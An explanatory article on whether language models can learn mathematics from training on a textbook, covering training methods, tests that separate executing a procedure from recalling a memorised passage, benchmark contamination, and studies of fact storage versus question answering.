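# Can a language model learn mathematics by being trained on a textbook?

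## What it means to train a model on a textbook

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model computes these probabilities from its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that change during training and stay fixed while the model answers. In the simplest case, training a model on a textbook means changing the weights so that the book's words become more probable. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan et al., 2026) describes such training as a common way to add the contents of manuals and technical documents to a model. A mathematics textbook raises a harder question because it is meant to teach the reader to do mathematics. Training on its text might give a model that ability, or it might only enable the model to repeat the book and answer questions about it.

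### Next-token training and its loss

In next-token training the model receives the opening of a passage and produces a probability for each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token the probability p, its loss on that token is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, write the loss on a document d as the average over all its tokens:

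L = −(1/|d|) Σₜ log P(dₜ | d₁, …, dₜ₋₁)

Here |d| is the number of tokens, and dₜ is the token at position t. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower L, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch of text. One full pass through the text is an epoch. The earlier tokens in the formula come from the book, not from the model's own output. So even if the model would have gotten the second line of a calculation wrong, it predicts the third line from the correct second line.

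Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has at each token. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

A low loss on a book the model has not seen is evidence that it has picked up regularities of mathematical writing in general. If the model has already trained on the book for many epochs, a low loss shows that it can predict that book's wording, and perhaps nothing more.

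The average loss can also be low when a model does badly on the tokens that matter most. For example, a page of 500 tokens might include five that are the results of calculations. A model that gives each of those five a probability of 0.01, and every other token a probability of 0.98, has an average loss of 0.066 and a perplexity of about 1.07, which is close to perfect even though the model has failed at every calculation on the page. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) discusses this weakness in long texts, and adds that a confident model with wrong answers can have a better perplexity than a less confident model that is right more often.

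Jiang and colleagues found that a model can reach a low loss on a text and still fail to answer most questions about it. They trained Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles about films of 2023 until the perplexity of the articles reached 1. The model then answered 27.6% of questions about the articles correctly, up from 9.5% before training. The model answered 72.2% correctly when it was given the relevant article in its input instead of the extra training.

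### Kinds of training

Almost every experiment on this subject starts from a pretrained model, which has already been trained to predict the next token in a very large and varied collection of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to later stages of training, points out that such a model may respond to a quiz question with another one, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

Continued pretraining resumes the same process on new raw documents, such as the chapters of a book. It is the most literal sense of "training on a textbook", and its effects can be small. Pulivarthi and colleagues applied it to a model with seven billion weights, using two technical books about IBM and Red Hat software. The model's accuracy on questions about one book rose from 25.6% to 29.7%, and on the other from 11.8% to 14.6%. Those questions concern facts about software, so the result is weak evidence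 about mathematics, but it is a reason not to assume that a model absorbs whatever text it trains on.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and desired answers. The model is given the prompt, and the loss has the same form as before but covers only the answer's tokens. Someone must first turn the book into such pairs. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) turned 2,118 mathematics textbooks into 380,292 questions with answers, most of them requests for proofs. They used other language models to extract the proofs and supply missing steps. A model trained on this collection sees questions and steps that were not in the books, so its successes don't show what it would have learned from the raw text.

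Both continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning can change all the weights, or they can leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The usual method for the latter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It replaces each chosen weight matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers; LoRA of rank 16 adjusts 131,072. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by an AI company, found that LoRA matches full training on small and medium-sized sets of examples and learns less efficiently once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found much the same when a small model trained on new documents: the lowest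 ranks fell slightly short of full training, and higher ranks matched or slightly exceeded it. A single textbook is a small dataset by these standards. If a model fails to learn from one, LoRA is an unlikely culprit unless the rank was very low.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer y to a problem x rather than learning to predict the book's sentences, and a checker returns a reward R(x, y). In the version that *Select and Improve* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training raises the average reward. A textbook can supply exercises with checkable answers, but its explanations don't affect the reward. Thinking Machines estimate that training on given text supplies information at every token, while reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per attempt, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits. That information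 can still help. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models trained with next-token prediction and then reinforcement learning did better at five-digit multiplication and school mathematics than models trained with next-token prediction alone. When a model trained in both ways solves a textbook's problems, its success may therefore come from the reinforcement learning rather than the text.

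Finally, a user can put the book in the model's context, or input, without changing its weights. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, lets a model consult a textbook over several rounds while it works on a proof.

### What a mathematics textbook contains

*Undergraduate students' self-reported use of mathematics textbooks* (Weinberg, Wiesner and colleagues, 2012) found that introductory university textbooks share a nearly uniform structure. The chapter text gives definitions, theorems, procedures and formulas, with worked examples in the text or just after it. Homework problems follow, and the back of the book often has short answers to some of them. More advanced books give much of their space to proofs. Some parts of a textbook describe a procedure and others carry it out, as a chapter on the greatest common divisor can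 illustrate.

| Part | What the chapter might print | Relation to the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. | Fixes what counts as a correct answer |
| Theorem | If dividing a by b leaves the remainder r, then a and b have the same greatest common divisor as b and r. | Gives the fact that makes the procedure work |
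| Proof | Any number that divides both a and b also divides r, and any number that divides both b and r also divides a. | Carries out an argument, without calculating any divisor |
| Rule | Divide the larger number by the smaller. Then divide the smaller by the remainder, and continue until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer. | Describes the procedure |
| Worked example | 252 = 2 × 105 + 42; 105 = 2 × 42 + 21; 42 = 2 × 21 + 0. The answer is 21. | Performs the procedure on one pair of numbers |
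| Exercise | Find the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299. | Requests a performance that the book may never print |

In the chapter, only the worked example shows the procedure being carried out. Students seem to value it accordingly. Of the 1,156 students Weinberg and colleagues surveyed, 89.4% reported using the examples and 63.3% the chapter text. Exercises supply many more inputs than examples do, but next-token training on an unanswered exercise only teaches a model to predict the question. An answer of "23" at the back of the book gives the model a result to predict, but none of the divisions that lead to it.

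Proofs do show reasoning, but rarely all of it. Fang and colleagues had language models search textbook proofs for missing steps, including those the author skipped with "obviously" or "clearly". The search produced 918,235 candidate gaps, of which 174,431 passed the filters and became training questions. These figures are rough, because models did the searching and much of the checking, but they suggest that published proofs leave a great deal for the reader to fill in.

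Most textbook exercises require little invention. *Mathematical problem solving in textbooks from twelve countries* (2019) compared 5,738 secondary-school tasks with the material printed before them. On average, a student could solve 81% of the algebra tasks and 71% of the geometry tasks by following a template from earlier in the book. A model that solves such tasks with new numbers has carried out a procedure without showing that it could devise one.

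### Storage, extraction, use and execution

The word "learned" can refer to four different outcomes of training. *Storage* means that the model can reproduce a passage or complete it from its opening words. Given "Divide the larger number by the smaller. Then", it continues with the book's rule. *Extraction* means that it can answer a differently worded question whose answer the passage states, such as "At what remainder does the calculation stop?" *Use* means that it can combine what the passage states with other knowledge to reach something unstated. For example, it can combine the printed result that 252 and 105 have the greatest common divisor 21 with what it has learned elsewhere about fractions, and conclude that 252/105 reduces to 12/5. *Execution* means that it can carry out the procedure on inputs the text never worked through, such as finding that the greatest common divisor of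 391 and 299 is 23.

A model can learn to reproduce a text without being able to answer questions about it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) describes models that could predict invented biographies almost perfectly but failed most questions about them. A model may also be able to carry out Euclid's method without being able to recite a line of the textbook, because it learned the method from many other texts.

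*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) defines separate losses for storing a rule and executing it. Let s be the text of the rule, c a context that points to it (such as its name), x an input and y the correct output. The loss on the rule's text is −log p(s | c), and the loss on executing it is −log p(y | c, x). Continued pretraining on a rule lowers the first loss, but the formulas don't imply that the second will also fall.

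### The sceptical argument

That gap between the two losses is the core of the case against learning mathematics from exposition. The case has four steps:

1. Training rewards predicting the text.
2. Text can be predicted by recall.
3. Exposition describes steps without performing them.
4. So nothing in the training pushes the model to acquire the procedure.

*Thinking Machines* (2025), an article on mathematical reasoning in language models (not the company of the same name), takes a similar view. It calls the objective of pretraining "purely linguistic" and says that pretraining teaches models to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts. But it acknowledges that pretraining also gives models considerable potential for creative and structured output.

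Premise 1 is true of continued pretraining by definition, as the loss formula shows, and false of reinforcement learning. People disagree about what follows from it, because calculating can be a good way to predict text. For example, a model predicting what comes after "391 = 1 × 299 +" in an unfamiliar text will do best if it can subtract. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) reports that small models trained only on next-token prediction learned to solve arithmetic problems absent from their training data. However, their training text included the solution steps, so the result does not test the claim about exposition.

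Whether a model can predict a text by recall alone (premise 2) depends on how many times it has trained on that text. It has nothing to recall on its first pass through an entirely new book, but after twenty passes it may need little besides recall. The relevant evidence is how the model's performance changes over repeated passes, or epochs, on the passages it trained on and on held-out material, which is kept out of training to serve as a test. When Pulivarthi and colleagues trained a model on documents about 24 invented companies, its loss on held-out questions reached its lowest point within seven epochs and then rose sharply. They attribute the rise to overfitting, in which a model relies on surface patterns of the wording. Even so, a model that could have used recall to make a prediction did not necessarily do so.

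Premise 3 holds for a textbook's statements of rules but not for its worked examples, so the argument applies more strongly to the exposition than to the book as a whole. Researchers can measure what the examples add by training one model on rules alone and another on rules with examples, then giving both the same new problems.

Experiments support a qualified version of the conclusion in step 4. Cook and colleagues report that making an instruction more probable "does not, in isolation, incentivise learning the corresponding behaviour", but they also find that the rest of the training data can determine whether the model learns it. Before training on a textbook, a pretrained model can often already divide and follow a rule that appears in its input. Storing a new rule in the weights might also connect the rule to those abilities, even though no term in the loss directly rewards the connection.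 The direct test is to train a model on a description of a rule with no worked examples, then give it inputs that are not worked through anywhere in its training data.

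## How to tell a learned procedure from a memorised passage

Suppose a textbook page defines a new operation, ⋆, by the formula

a ⋆ b = a² − 3b

and works two cases: 5 ⋆ 2 = 25 − 6 = 19, and 7 ⋆ 4 = 49 − 12 = 37. A model trains on the page, and a researcher then asks it questions about ⋆ without putting the page in the prompt. If the model answers correctly, it may have learned to carry out the operation. But it may instead be recalling the page, or recalling similar problems from the rest of its training data. It may also be using a shortcut, meaning a simpler rule that agrees with a² − 3b on common inputs and fails on others. No single question rules out all of these, so the researcher needs several.

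### Six tests for one operation

| Test | Right answer | What a right answer rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the definition | a² − 3b | None of the rival explanations | Recall of the page |
| New input: 8 ⋆ 5 | 49 | Copying a result from the page | A similar problem elsewhere, or a shortcut |
| Larger numbers: 123 ⋆ 45 | 14,994 | Shortcuts that fit only small or typical inputs | The same formula learned from another text |
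| Composition: (2 ⋆ 1) ⋆ 3 | −8 | Recall of single results | The same formula learned from another text |
| Inverse: 4 ⋆ b = 1 | b = 5 | A pattern that runs only from inputs to output | Trial and error, or a lucky guess |
| Changed rule: 8 ⋆ 5 if a ⋆ b = a² + 3b | 79 | Automatic recall of the old rule | General skill at following a rule in the prompt |

Reciting the definition shows only that a model has stored it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it would be better evidence of understanding in a person. People misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways, so a short exam with well-chosen questions can catch them. The same exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. To check this, the researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and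 psychology, and then apply them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time, but after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example of it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but we still need to test whether a model can carry out a procedure, even if it defines it correctly.

The answer to 8 ⋆ 5 is 64 − 15 = 49. This answer isn't on the page, so the model can't have copied it from there, but it could still have used a shortcut. In both worked cases b is 3 less than a, which makes a² − 3b equal to a² − 3a + 9. A model using this second formula would ignore b and still get both worked cases and 8 ⋆ 5 right. It would fail on 8 ⋆ 1, where the right answer is 61 and the shortcut gives 49. A model is unlikely to learn exactly this formula, but it could learn other rules that work only for some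 numbers, since some models seem to do ordinary arithmetic by combining many such rules. Test inputs should therefore differ from the worked cases in pattern as well as in value.

For 123 ⋆ 45, the model has to compute 15,129 − 135 = 14,994, while the shortcut gives 14,769. There are nearly a million pairs of positive whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that gets a random sample of them right is almost certainly not recalling results. It might have learned the formula from another text, though, such as a puzzle book that uses a different symbol for it. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the formula can still get 123² wrong.

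In (2 ⋆ 1) ⋆ 3 the model has to use its first result, 1, as an input, which gives 1 − 9 = −8. With the brackets moved, 2 ⋆ (1 ⋆ 3) is 28, so the question also tests whether the model follows the grouping. Models can fail at composition even when they can explain how it works. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes invented operators that are combined into longer ones. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly explained how to combine them but then left out the last operation. In an experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), GPT-3.5 was trained only on inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names. It could then write definitions for most of the functions and invert them, but it beat the baseline by only 6% when composing them.

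To solve 4 ⋆ b = 1, the model can rearrange 16 − 3b = 1, or it can try b = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 13, 10, 7, 4 and 1. Both methods require the formula, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model has learned it. However, 5 is easy to guess, so the researcher would want to ask many such questions. A wrong answer may mean only that the model is poor at algebra.

The last test gives the textbook's symbol a new meaning. If the prompt states that a ⋆ b = a² + 3b, the right answer to 8 ⋆ 5 is 79, and a model that answers 49 has used the textbook's definition instead. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found this behaviour with much more familiar rules. The score of a model with seven billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when questions stated rules that contradict ordinary mathematics. On a question that put addition and subtraction ahead of multiplication and division, the model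 still worked in the usual order.

An answer of 79 is weak evidence about what the model learned from the page, because the new rule is in the prompt. The same limit applies to *KOR-Bench* (2024), which also supplies the rule with the question. Its operations look much like ⋆ (one is a ∞ b = a² + b²).

Changing the rule in the training text gives a stronger test. One copy of the model trains on the original page, and another trains on a page that defines a ⋆ b = a² + 3b, with the worked cases recalculated to match. When the prompt doesn't state the rule, the copy trained on the original page should answer 49 and the other should answer 79. Puzzle books and general skill at arithmetic can't explain that difference, because only the page differs.

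### Slips, familiar methods and formulas learned by heart

Suppose a model answers 123 ⋆ 45 with 15,004, and its working shows 123² = 15,139 followed by 15,139 − 135 = 15,004. The method is right, but one multiplication is wrong. A grader who looked only at the final answer would give this model the same mark as a model that had never seen ⋆.

Slips matter more as calculations get longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simple calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a language model never corrects itself and each step independently succeeds with probability p, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99 that is about 95% for 5 steps and 38% for 95 steps. They argue that researchers have mistaken such failures for an inability to reason. In their own tests, they gave models the plan and all the facts they needed. Accuracy on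 each step also fell as a model's earlier mistakes piled up in its context. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps.

Checking a model's working can separate an arithmetic slip from a wrong method. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a written arithmetic procedure and checked each step against the model's own earlier values, so that one slip did not make every later step count as wrong. Average accuracy on the final answer fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step ones. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but wrong operands and skipped steps, which are failures to follow the method, grew from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as the procedures got longer.

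A correct final answer can also mislead. Seven of the models reached the right answer despite a wrong step on 12–20% of the problems. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports the reverse for Claude Sonnet 4. In all 31 of its errors on one set of seven-step logic problems, every step was right but the final answer was wrong. A study of ⋆ should therefore score both the working and the answer.

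Another hard case is a method that the model already knows under a different name. If a page presented Euclid's method as "the remainder ladder", a model might recognise it and run it well, having learned little from the page except the name. Rao and colleagues tested this by giving models truth tables for logical operators with invented names. One of these, ZENT, had the same table as the standard operator XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. On chains of five operations, no model did significantly better with one name than with the other. Less familiar logic did much more harm than a new name. On chains of eight or nine operations, Llama 3.1 70B scored 92–96% with ZENT but only about 66% with operators whose logic was also less familiar.

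Those truth tables were in the prompt, so the result is about reading rather than training. A training experiment can borrow the idea by testing the model on the method's usual name before training it on the page. The procedure in the ⋆ example is only partly new, since any capable model can already square, multiply by 3 and subtract, and the page adds only how to combine these operations. If the model could not answer 8 ⋆ 5 before training and can afterwards, that still counts as learning a procedure, but it doesn't show that a page could teach a skill whose parts are all new.

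Someone who has memorised the quadratic formula can solve any quadratic equation without knowing where the formula comes from. This person can execute the procedure, and the same standard should apply to a model. A model that recalls "a² − 3b" word for word and then substitutes 8 and 5 is relying on memory, but in a way that works for every input. The tests should therefore exclude memorised results but allow memorised rules. Someone who can use a formula may still be unable to derive it or notice when it doesn't apply, so those abilities need separate tests. A bare definition like ⋆ can't be used to test derivation because there is nothing to derive. With Euclid's method, a researcher could ask why the last divisor must divide both of the original numbers.

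### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close equivalents. The model may then recall an answer that it appears to work out. Using an invented operation reduces this risk, but the exercises in a real textbook may appear on many websites, often with solutions.

One way to detect contamination is to give a model the start of a test question and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a set released later. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of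 contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B, but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo models.

This check misses equivalent questions that are worded differently. Another book might ask, "Let p ◇ q mean the square of p less three times q. Find 8 ◇ 5." This shares almost no wording with the ⋆ question but has the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of those equivalents.

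They then trained the model on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. It did not improve on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there. A good score on held-out exercises from the chapter a model trained on may therefore reflect familiarity with that chapter's style of question rather than a learned procedure. Inverse and composition questions are a better check if the chapter contains none.

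Researchers can also make new questions, either by altering old ones, as Google did to check its mathematics model Minerva, or by generating them from scratch. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that produces random arithmetic expressions. They used it to investigate why reinforcement learning improved Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. On the new expressions, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

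### MatheMagic

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, generate new questions and change the rules of arithmetic as well. Their program takes ordinary calculations from a collection of school word problems and applies one of nine alterations, choosing the details at random when it builds the test. Six of the nine would affect 123 + 10 as follows:

| Alteration | Result for 123 + 10 |
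|---|---|
| Negate the result | −133 |
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | cos 60° + 10 = 10.5 |
| Let + mean × | 1,230 |
| Write the result in base 8 | 205 |
| Rotate the digits | 312 + 1 = 313, which becomes 331 |
| Swap the digits 1 and 2 | 213 + 20 = 233, which becomes 133 |

In the last row, the altered answer is the same as the ordinary one. This was true of 19.8% of the questions, so a model that ignored the alterations would still score about 20%.

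One version of the test states the rule in the prompt, and another gives only solved examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the rule and no examples, but 47.3% with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 scored 83.7% from the rule and 87.7% from the examples. Weaker models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic.

To test whether new rules are hard in themselves, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.3% on these questions, compared with 19.5% when familiar operators had swapped meanings. Most of the difficulty came from overriding what the model already knew about the symbols. In this respect, a textbook that introduces a new symbol such as ⋆ should be easier to learn from than one that gives + a new meaning.

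Qwen2.5 7B was also trained on solved examples of one altered rule at a time, and each resulting model was tested on questions that used the same rule. Accuracy rose by more than 50 points for negation and for trigonometric replacement. It rose only a little for changing the number base and for rotating digits, and it fell for swapping digits. Training on one rule also lowered scores on the others.

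Two of the weak results have likely explanations. Changing the base is hard even when a model is given the rule. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored only 43.6% with both the rule and 512 examples in its prompt. Rotating digits leaves the ordinary answer correct in 65% of questions, so there was less room to improve. The experiment gives some evidence that a model can learn a simple procedure from worked examples, but it doesn't test learning from a written rule, because the training data didn't include one.

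Another problem is that the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which had only been through pretraining, but compared the results with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had also been trained to follow instructions. The reported differences therefore combine the effect of the altered arithmetic with whatever gap already existed between the two versions. The base model's score on each rule before training would have separated the two.

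### Measuring the score before training

The gain from training is the model's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, measured with the same questions, prompts and scoring. A base model's starting score is hard to measure because it depends heavily on the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models improved by about 60% on mathematics problems when the researchers removed the chat template, the fixed wording that normally surrounds a user's message. If the starting score comes from a prompt that suits the model badly, training can appear to teach mathematics when it mainly teaches the model to handle that prompt. Wu and colleagues concluded that this effect accounted for much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers they examined had reported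 starting scores well below the official ones, which left the size of the real improvement unclear.

Chance also strongly affects scores on small tests. The 2024 AIME, a competition that many researchers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. When they re-evaluated several small models under uniform conditions, the reported improvements on AIME fell within the range the starting model reached by chance. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

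Before training, a model may respond that ⋆ is unfamiliar and score 0%. After training on any page of invented operations, it may start giving numbers, and some will be right by luck. *Connecting the Dots* deals with a similar problem by testing the trained model on the wrong function name and counting how often it still gives the answer that belongs to the right one. For ⋆, the researcher could train another copy of the model on a page about a different operation and test that copy on 8 ⋆ 5.

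It also helps to test the original model with the page in its prompt. Suppose it scores 0% without the page and 95% with it, and the trained model scores 60% without it. Training has then taught the model much, but not all, of what it could do by reading the page. If the original model scored only 60% with the page, the trained model's remaining errors would more likely come from trouble with the arithmetic than from a failure to learn the rule. If the original model already scored 60% without the page, as it might on exercises from a real textbook, a score of 60% after training would be no evidence that it had learned anything from the book.

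## Storing a passage and answering questions from it

The common claim that language models store text without being able to answer questions about it comes from a study by Allen-Zhu and Li. They used invented facts, which no model could know beforehand, about where made-up people were born and whom they work for. These facts are far simpler than mathematics, but the same difficulty applies to the definitions and rules in a textbook. If a model can recite a rule only after seeing its opening words, it will struggle to find the rule when a problem requires it.

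### One hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with six attributes each: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. They drew the first five independently at random, so a person's employer can't be guessed from their university. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ" and "had a professional role at Meta Platforms". In the basic version of the data, each person had one biography, the attributes always came in the same order, and the name appeared only in the first sentence.

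The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on these biographies alone, so it began without any knowledge of English. After 540 passes through the biographies, they fine-tuned it on six questions and answers about each person in one half of the population, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it on the same six questions about each person in the other half. The model had already trained on the biographies of everyone in the test half, and it had seen how the questions work.

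The model still failed most of the test. It predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies correctly more than 99% of the time and learned the answers about the fine-tuning half almost perfectly, but it averaged 9.7% on questions about the other half. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, accounted for more than half of its correct answers. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

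Changing the biographies worked much better:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wordings in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording in random orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings in random orders | 96.6% |

The extra biographies only restate the old facts, and shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. A single shuffled biography gave slightly worse results than a single standard one, probably because the birth date no longer had a fixed place next to the name.

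### Where the model keeps a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity while the model's own weights stay fixed (in this study, apart from a small adjustment to the input layer). They placed probes at six points in each biography, just before each attribute, to see how early they could read a fact such as the employer.

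In models trained on single biographies, the probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before it in the biography. In terms of probabilities, training on a fixed biography improves

P(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, major)

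but a question about the employer requires

P(employer | name).

The fixed biographies don't train the second probability directly, but shuffling does whenever the sentence about the employer comes first, next to the name. With five random orders, that happens at least once for about 60% of people. In models trained on five shuffled rewordings, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any had appeared in the text.

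A second type of probe received only the person's name, and its accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions across all versions of the data. Models that read text in both directions, like Google's BERT, also did poorly on most attributes, so left-to-right prediction does not fully explain the difficulty.

Something similar holds in much larger models with real knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took 70 relations that pretrained models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the places without explaining the code, then tested them on others. To answer "crab" for Munich after learning it for Paris, a model has to use what it knows about the two cities.

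Across relations, success on the held-out names correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could extract the original answer before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could produce the original fact, how often the names occur in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. The experiment covered eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. These findings are correlational and concern facts from pretraining rather than a newly learned document, but they are some evidence that the biography result isn't specific to tiny models.

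### Questions and other people's biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to get a model to answer questions from a single biography of each person, without rewriting the biographies. One was to mix the questions into the first training. A model trained on everyone's biography and on questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. It learned facts from the questions first and only later connected them to the biographies, which the researchers compare to a student studying to pass the test. Questions made up about 80% of the entries in the training mix, a much larger share than in ordinary pretraining data.

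The other way was to add varied text about different people. The researchers created a second group of 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded, shuffled biographies each, while everyone in the original group kept a single biography. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the added text apparently has to resemble the text it is meant to help the model learn.

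Pretraining data already covers most elementary mathematics in many wordings, so a pretrained model may store a new definition from a textbook in a more usable way than a model trained from scratch would.

However, *Facts in Stats* (2025), another controlled study of models trained on facts in different templates, found that more variety improved results only with enough training. When training was short, a moderate amount of variety worked best. Retraining only a model's final layer on varied text did not repair the damage from uniform text, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's view that fine-tuning often comes too late.

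### Pretrained models

The biography experiments leave out much of what happens when someone trains a modern model on a book. The models were small, the facts were isolated, and the models had no earlier knowledge to connect them to. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a later study of film articles by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama model with seven billion weights, but Jiang and colleagues describe their own result as different.

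Both descriptions are partly right. Jiang and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama-2 on the articles in several ways:

| Training | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions about other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions about other films, mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions first, then questions with their articles, then the new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
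| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

As with the biographies, questions helped more when they came early than when they came last. But training on the articles alone still partly worked. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Llama-2 had already learned from its varied pretraining data how to retrieve facts in response to questions.

They also point out that a sentence in an article may not name the article's subject. In the article on *Oppenheimer*, for example, the sentence about Jennifer Lame's editing doesn't name the film. To answer "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?", the model must have connected that sentence to the title during training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that replacing "she" with the person's full name made facts easier to extract. Mathematics textbooks contain many similar references, such as "the method above" and "this condition".

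Two other studies used invented facts in more realistic training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, and added passages about fictional entities. They adjusted how often the passages appeared so that the model would learn the facts by the end of training. The trained model correctly answered 25% of questions about these facts without any examples in the prompt.

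In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Gemma models on news articles, blog posts and other documents about made-up events. These documents made up 5% of the training text, and the rest was ordinary web text. Raising the share to 50% or more seemed to make the models memorise the documents word for word without learning the facts any better.

They also trained models on bare outlines of the same events. The outlines improved accuracy on questions the least, even though they stated the facts most directly. There were fewer outlines, so the models were trained on each one more often, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a formula sheet would be better training material than the chapter it summarises.

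### Commercial fine-tuning in 2024

The claim's reputation comes partly from people's experience with commercial fine-tuning services. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested OpenAI's and Google's services in *FineTuneBench*. They trained five models on questions and answers about recent news and fictional people, then asked the same questions in different words.

| Model | News: original question | News: reworded | People: original question | People: reworded |
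|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
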